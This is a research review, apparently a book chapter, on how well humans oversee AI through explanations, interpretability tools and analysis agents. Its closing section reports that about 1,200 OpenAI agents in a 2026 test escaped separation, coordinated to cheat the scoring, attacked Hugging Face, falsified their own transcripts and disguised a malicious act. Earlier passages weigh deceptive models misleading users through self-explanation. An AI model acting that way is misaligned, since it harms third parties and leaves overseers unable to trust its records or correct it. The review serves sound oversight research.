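The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, even though they had the information they needed to notice the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

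Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment, and their other two experiments support this. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the visible formula no longer did any harm. In the final experiment, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that a second program could issue such warnings, though it would catch only oddities it could recognise.

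The formula did help the researchers work out which apartments would mislead the model. They could study the model as a whole, while the participants had to judge one apartment at a time. So knowing how a model works can help someone design a test that exposes its mistakes, even if it does not help them notice a mistake in a particular case.

### People and AI as a team

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood the AI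 better.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when an expert had written them.

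These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose a person only has to accept or reject each answer. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *A* the share of right answers she accepts and *O* the share of wrong answers she accepts, then she judges correctly in this share of cases:

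*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)

If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and an explanation raises *A* from 90 to 95 per cent and *O* from 40 to 60 per cent, her accuracy rises from 88.5 to about 92 per cent, but she misses 60 per cent of the AI's mistakes instead of 40. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show an improvement, even though the explanation would make things worse if her job were to watch for rare but serious failures.

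Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

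People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment in the analysis, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People alone identified 81 per cent of birds correctly, and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

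The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creative work such as writing, although that gain could be due to chance. Judging whether a model is safe is a decision task. Explanations had no significant effect in the pooled results.

The experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. People may have understood more, or may just have followed a stronger AI more often. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI did different parts of the task. But both associations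 are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Keeping a person involved can make sense even when the person and the AI together score lower than the AI alone. Using the AI alone as the baseline means assuming it could safely do the job by itself, but the overseer is there because it might not be safe. Vaccaro and colleagues say that comparing the pair with people alone can be useful when an AI does not share human values. However, people were worst at checking the AI on tasks where it was better than they were, and AI systems are getting better at most tasks.

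### Making people think, or making checks easy

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom think through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and gave an explanation, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

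When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately accepted it 64 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People who had to make their own choice, wait or ask before seeing the suggestion accepted it 48 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. The three methods worked about equally well. But people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so most of the harm from bad advice remained. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the delays made almost no difference to accuracy. People who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick a less safe one.

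In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept an AI's answer unchecked because they have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that many explanations take as much effort to check as doing the task. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and others read the route as a list of steps such as "left, up, right".

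Explanations that highlighted a route through the maze made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance on the largest ones, which take a lot of work to solve unaided. Explanations that listed the steps were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small extra test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

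In the maze studies, the explanation showed the simulated AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake. A wrong answer from an activation decoder may show no such sign. The maze studies therefore support explanations that make mistakes easy to see, which are much rarer than explanations that are easy to read.

### Explanations written by language models

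Language models can produce a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, much as Bansal and colleagues had found. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave links to sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

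Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. Participants, who had finished high school, saw hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

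| What people saw | Right answers accepted (per cent) | Wrong answers accepted (per cent) | Chance that an accepted answer was right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 52.7 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 59.1 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost the same number of wrong ones. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better, because it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer did best, but with 25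 people in each group, the improvement on wrong answers was about seven judgments out of a hundred, which could easily be chance.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time and the full trace 57 per cent, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards, without any record of how the first one had worked. People's sense of having understood was evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation was faithful, meaning that it matched what the model computed.

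Recchia and colleagues tested whether people answer questions more accurately after reading arguments for both possible answers. The 192 participants could also talk to the language model GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, but the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Reading the arguments first did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching online, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were incorrect.

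The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which again used LSAT questions. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5 per cent, those given explanations by experts scored 55.5 per cent, and those given explanations written by a language model scored 72.5 per cent. The model itself scored 60 per cent, so explanations can help people outperform the model they are checking. But even the group with the best explanations corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

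### Watching agents work

People who oversee an agent have to judge a long series of actions, and many tools give them a log or summary of those actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that works through a web browser. The first of its three studies, each with 12 people, included a task to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The person and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

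The participants found the full log tiring to read, so the researchers tried shorter displays. Participants found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and the flowchart gave them more of that kind of evidence. The final design instead listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely, but one would expect an explanation that only increases trust to raise confidence without improving accuracy.

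Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks did not detect. People readily noticed the failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers take similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

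The older findings therefore mostly hold for language models and agents. People still accept many wrong answers, and explanations that make them faster or more confident may not help them catch errors. The exceptions, such as the LSAT result, show that the outcome depends on the task and the kind of explanation.

### What a person's approval is worth

A check adds information if the person treats right and wrong answers differently. With *A* and *O* as before, her approval changes the odds that an answer is right as follows:

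odds after approval = odds before × *A* / *O*

Suppose an AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. If a reviewer approves 67.7 per cent of its right answers and 46.9 per cent of its wrong ones, as Palod and colleagues' best group did, an answer she approves has a 96.5 per cent chance of being right. If she approved 95 per cent of right answers and only 10 per cent of wrong ones, that chance would be 99.4 per cent. If she approves both equally often, it stays at 95 per cent. A law can require her approval, but it can't make her approve right answers more often than wrong ones.

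An overseer's judgments are more likely to differ from the AI's when she knows something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who questioned a language model had done better than the model alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model did worse. People had probably outperformed the model by answering what they already knew and accepting its answers for the rest, rather than by exposing its errors through questioning. This advantage will shrink as models learn more. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), people could stop AI-assisted social science projects at set points. Reliability improved most on a historical dataset with unusual conventions that few publications discuss, which fits the same pattern.

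People can also do better than the AI's own account if they have other evidence that is easy to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked a model's verdicts on factual claims and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. 64 per cent of them opened both passages every time. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this experiment, and people often used the passages to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Rereading the AI's answer is no substitute for such evidence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors, and those who relied on it most kept going back to what it had written.

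In the sabotage audit described earlier, Samuel Bowman had direct evidence of this kind, because the transcripts showed what each model had done. Someone who receives only a feature's label or a decoder's sentence has less to go on, though this is an inference, because these experiments mostly tested lay people on short tasks, not auditors with white-box tools. Auditors have more training and may have more time. They also face errors that a model might conceal, whereas most of the mistakes in these experiments were ordinary ones.

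An auditor can use the easiest remedy from the experiments, which is to write down what she expects before she opens a tool's report. Her employer can also estimate *A* and *O* directly by mixing known faults into the work she reviews and counting how many she approves.

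## Tools designed to teach people about a model

In the oversight experiments, people judged particular answers, and any explanation came with the answer. Some researchers want to build tools that teach people about the model itself, so they can predict what it will do in cases they haven't seen. A program can do most of the teaching, but the tool works only if the person learns something.

### Learning from a conversation

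Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help explain themselves. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, builds a picture of what the user knows, and uses it to help the user understand the model better.

The proposal has three core properties. The model takes the initiative, for instance by clearing up a confusion the user hasn't noticed. The conversation runs over many turns. Each side builds a mental model of the other, which is a working idea, possibly rough and incomplete, of how the other thinks.

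Suppose a developer wants to know why a chatbot refuses some harmless medical questions, and suspects that the word "overdose" triggers the refusals. The chatbot could infer her suspicion from her questions, show her a question containing "overdose" that it answers normally, and then ask her to predict which of several new questions it will refuse. It could use her wrong guesses to decide what to explain next.

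Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as tracing a circuit or training a probe, which examine the model's internals without its cooperation. These methods produce something other people can check, such as a circuit diagram, and are often meant to account for everything the model does on a task. A conversation covers only what comes up. It also produces no diagram, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end.

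Most interpretability researchers treat an explanation as a means to another goal, such as finding a bug. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake. They worry that models will improve faster than people's understanding of them, and that lay people will fall furthest behind. Some of their reasons are practical. Developers who have kept up will be better prepared if a new model suddenly behaves differently, and the researchers hope that understanding will help against gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence to AI systems.

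It is hard to test whether such a conversation works because the user's replies are part of the method, so two people who start with the same question can end up with different explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues accept the difficulty and suggest using language models in place of users while researchers develop a method, then giving real users a prediction test. The developer in the example would predict which new medical questions the chatbot will refuse, and her score would be the share she got right. A fair test would also need a second group who read the same example questions without the conversation.

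### When the teacher is unreliable

A deceptive model makes a bad teacher, and understanding the user could make it more dangerous by helping it choose the false explanation she is most likely to believe. A model that merely flatters people would also do harm. It might tell the developer that she was right about "overdose" even if she wasn't.

Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people deliberately and successfully. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They argued in 2025 that most advanced models were still largely cooperative, and that people should learn what they could from them in the meantime.

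Neel Nanda, one of the five researchers behind the proposal, has said separately that the main goal for Nanda is still to interpret models that may be deceptive, and guesses that agentic interpretability is not at its strongest there. Nanda argues more modestly that asking a model what it was doing is the obvious first step, and reports that in internal experiments careful prompting often solved a problem without sparse autoencoders. Nanda also worries that models that understand human psychology better would be better at deceiving people, and would hesitate to make these techniques standard practice before there are better solutions to deception.

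An honest model can also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often can't state the rules they follow. They suggest that the user and the model work out the pattern together, with the user inventing new situations and the model responding to them. This is safer than asking the model for its reasons, because the user can see what it does in each situation without having to trust its explanation.

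The main reply to the worry about deception is that researchers can check what a model tells them against its internals. Kim and colleagues imagine an "open-model surgery", in which researchers switch off connections or amplify activations while talking to the model, and ask it to explain what has changed. They compare it to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. For example, a model might say it recommended a drug because of the trial results. If suppressing a feature for the drug's manufacturer makes the recommendation disappear, the model's explanation was incomplete. Barez similarly proposes inserting an unrelated concept into the activations and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

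Some evidence suggests that such comparisons can expose a false account. In the prime-number experiment by Huang and colleagues, the decoder's output was much more likely than the model's to mention the supplied answer. But activation decoders are often wrong, so when a decoder and a model disagree, a researcher doesn't know which to believe. Altering the model gives better evidence. But in the drug example, the alteration would expose the omission regardless of the model's account of it, and the conversation would mainly help the researchers decide which feature to suppress.

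Another option is to have a different model explain the one being studied. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant for people who find interpretability software too fragmented or too dependent on coding. The user uploads a model and asks a question in plain language. A language model rewrites the question, a router sends it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the assistant explains the output alongside an interactive chart. Because the uploaded model doesn't write the explanation, it can't use the explanation to deceive the user. The assistant can still misread the tool's output, as the investigator agents in *AuditBench* sometimes did, and the user may not notice if the explanation is fluent.

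### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best-known attempt to teach people something from inside a model used AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, and involved no conversation. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

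AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some weaker lines that it had considered. They recorded the network's activations at each step and looked for a vector *v*, a list of weights on the activations, that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

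Here *z*⁺ₜ is the set of activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the set for a weaker line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If AlphaZero chooses lines that keep its pieces active, for example, *v* might measure how active the pieces are. The method favours vectors in which most weights are zero, to keep each concept simple. It doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance, and it can also find concepts that a line avoids if the inequality is reversed.

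The researchers searched positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, to find ideas the program had learned late in training. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, and two filters removed these.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers collected puzzles for each concept, which were other positions where the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a weaker one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from the puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so it was learning something more specific than good chess. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

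The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in the activations from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced its vector more accurately than the human ones did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passed matched AlphaZero's games better than it matched a sample of human games, but a grandmaster could still have known it.

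The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

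| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where a black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still be better off, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

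### How much the chess result supports

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls, a standard error calculated across concepts in the usual way can't be much below 0.3. The improvement is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than the published figure implies.

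The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with so few per concept, the first round could easily have been harder. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who already look for such moves. A control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, could have settled the question. The researchers made that comparison only for the program that acted as the student.

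Professional players can improve without being taught concepts extracted from a model. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a page of course notes, compares the chess study with research on Go by Shin and colleagues, who analysed 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players made better decisions, and novel moves became more common and better. AlphaGo may not be the only reason, but the result makes it plausible that the grandmasters in the chess study also gained from seeing excellent play rather than from the particular concepts.

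Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that the world's best players can learn something from a few dozen well-chosen examples of a stronger program's play. It provides little evidence about whether ordinary users could learn from a language model. The grandmasters' understanding was also partial. They could predict more of AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

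### New words for a model's concepts

The chess study used puzzles partly to avoid putting AlphaZero's ideas into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think people will need new words for such ideas. A researcher who finds a neuron that tracks whether a film review is positive may label it "sentiment" and then assume it works like human sentiment. With an invented word, she would be more likely to remember that she still has to find out what it means. Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words to long descriptions in ordinary language, which they consider awkward to use and combine.

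Their argument assumes that models and people have different concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers the figure fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Human concepts are therefore harder to find there, but that alone doesn't show what the network uses instead.

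Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, until prompts that contain the word produce the desired kind of answer. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a word for the kind of answer that the model Gemma rates highly. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe and talked about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The effect on scores was small, with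 averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but a user could learn from this that Gemma rates answers differently than she would.

A user can also ask the model what the new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack". They tested it by substituting it for the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs. It also cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

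Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words like "lack" in "lack answer", which a model takes to mean a short answer but few people would understand that way. Because of such words, a description can pass the plug-in test and still be useless for teaching people. Tests of agentic interpretability could have the same problem if language models stood in for users.

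Longer descriptions of the new words did better than single-word synonyms. The researchers gave Gemma a questionnaire about each new word and had a Gemini model summarise the answers. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average, the summaries 83 per cent and the best synonyms 39 per cent. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the summary closed only 32 per cent, while the word itself closed all of it. Researchers could test whether the summaries teach people anything by showing them to volunteers and asking what each word will make the model do.

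### The doctor who asks why

Many people who rely on AI systems don't want to learn how they work. Barez has these people in mind. His iron-deficiency example would go as follows:

1. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms, and a diagnostic model suggests a condition. The doctor has doubts and asks why.
2. An agent turns the question into hypotheses about what influenced the model. It tests them with an activation decoder and other white-box tools.
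3. The agent answers in medical language. The model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in this age group and fits the other symptoms.
4. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, or another illness is more likely. She says that the assumption doesn't apply and asks for a correction.
5. The agent finds the features or circuits responsible for the assumption, compares several ways of editing them, and picks the one it expects to do the least damage.
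6. The agent changes the model permanently, tests it on related cases and reports back. The model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

Barez presents this as a research agenda, not a finished system. To test whether explanations help experts catch errors, he proposes having experts review predictions that include known mistakes. Some would see the new explanations, while others would see either no explanation or the model's stated reasoning. The researchers would measure how many mistakes each group caught, how quickly it caught them, and how often it rejected correct predictions. An explanation that increased overreliance would count as a failure even if the experts liked it.

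The third step depends on finding out what the model's components do. Barez gives the example of a neuron that is active when a patient is 72. It might detect age, risk factors, or numbers above 50. If the agent mistakes a risk detector for an age detector and suppresses it to remove an age bias, the model will also lose some legitimate judgement about risk. Barez suggests that the agent compare young patients with many risk factors to old patients with few.

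Checking the correction is difficult too. In another example, a doctor wants a model to ignore hair colour when it recommends surgery. The system adjusts the model so that the decoder answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters, then asks the decoder again to confirm the change. But the adjustment might change the decoder's answer without stopping hair colour from influencing the recommendations. A more independent check would be to change only the hair colour in a set of patient records and see whether the recommendations change.

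The expert may also be mistaken. Barez describes a patient who has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the explanation lists its neglect of jet lag as a flaw. A doctor could then adjust the model to give jet lag more weight in future. But breathlessness after a long flight is a known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill. A doctor who accepted that explanation would make the model worse for this patient and later ones. A permanent change probably needs review by a second expert, or at least an easy way to undo it.

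Some newer studies test parts of this idea. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three developers rated 54 automatically generated hypotheses about AI training on the board game Diplomacy. They had helped build the training system but had no experience with interpretability. Hypotheses from the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders scored 95 per cent for helpfulness, against 75 per cent for the other. This suggests that developers can find such output useful without interpretability experience, but three people's ratings don't show that it would help them catch a mistake. High ratings can also go to misleading explanations. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated an argument highly even though it was unrelated to how the model had reached its answer.

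*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses measures closer to the ones Barez wants. In its online experiment, people checked answers from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and gave feedback on them. The researchers measured how often people correctly judged whether an answer was right, and how often their feedback on a wrong answer led the model to correct it. A test of Barez's system would need both measures and a count of the correct answers that each permanent edit made wrong for other patients.

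## Relying on AI analysts when there is too much to read

People can check an explanation, or learn from it, if they have time to read it and the evidence behind it. But AI agents now leave records far longer than anyone can read, so investigators have other AI agents, called analysis agents, read much of this material and report back. The investigators then have to decide which parts of the reports to trust and which to check.

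### A record as long as ten thousand novels

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attempt to establish what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. *Humans can’t fight AI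 with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel and 2,000 working hours a year, three people would need about 13 years to read them.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. They used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Much of the work went like this:

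1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the passages that seemed to show the behaviour, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others. It sometimes had subagents read whole transcripts and answer questions about them.
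4. The analysis agent wrote a report with its conclusions and the best examples.
5. The investigators read the report, or part of it, and compared some of its claims with the transcripts.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for three people to read. The investigators ran 12 of these searches over the full set of transcripts, but they had no time to read or use much of the final analysis from three of the searches, including one about attempts to evade security checks.

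People still decided what the agents looked for and what counted as finding it. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at about 50 per cent. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depends on the definition.

A search also finds only what someone thought to look for. Sloan points out in *digital pantograph* that people who read documents themselves come away with new questions as well as answers. In the investigation, a search for deception did not pick up that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. The investigators learned of this on their last visit, from follow-up work on that search, and then wrote a new search for it. The new search found 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, but still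 missed at least one case they knew about.

### The check that exposed the missing agents

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check how much of the activity these covered, they drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent found the writers of only three of those.

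OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and found six, so the analysis agent had missed half the matches. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the data, and 93 of them to the exact action that produced the message.

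The new data changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, they did not know about the falsified entries, the main coordinating agent or the broad structure of the agents' projects until the third visit, and they understood much of this only on its last day. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that the investigators had seen agents assign and veto one another's work, but could not tell whether this had any practical effect or was a sort of play-acting.

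More computing power would not have solved the problem on the second visit, because the 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. Analysis agents could have read them ten times and would only have described that minority in more detail. The random sample worked because its messages came from a separate record, which OpenAI had not selected to match the transcripts.

### Errors, sympathy and the possibility of lies

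Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A model that sorted messages by topic could not reliably separate attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

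Greenblatt adds that the reports were often overconfident or very hard to understand. Each analysis agent could read only a tiny part of the record at a time, and agents may have had trouble getting useful work out of their subagents.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious act against Hugging Face, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Another analysis agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the write-up might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. But those agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval did not excuse the act.

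Such an error affects more than one fact. The investigators relied on the agents to choose anecdotes as well as summarise them, and they suspect that their overall impression was too charitable, or that it overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

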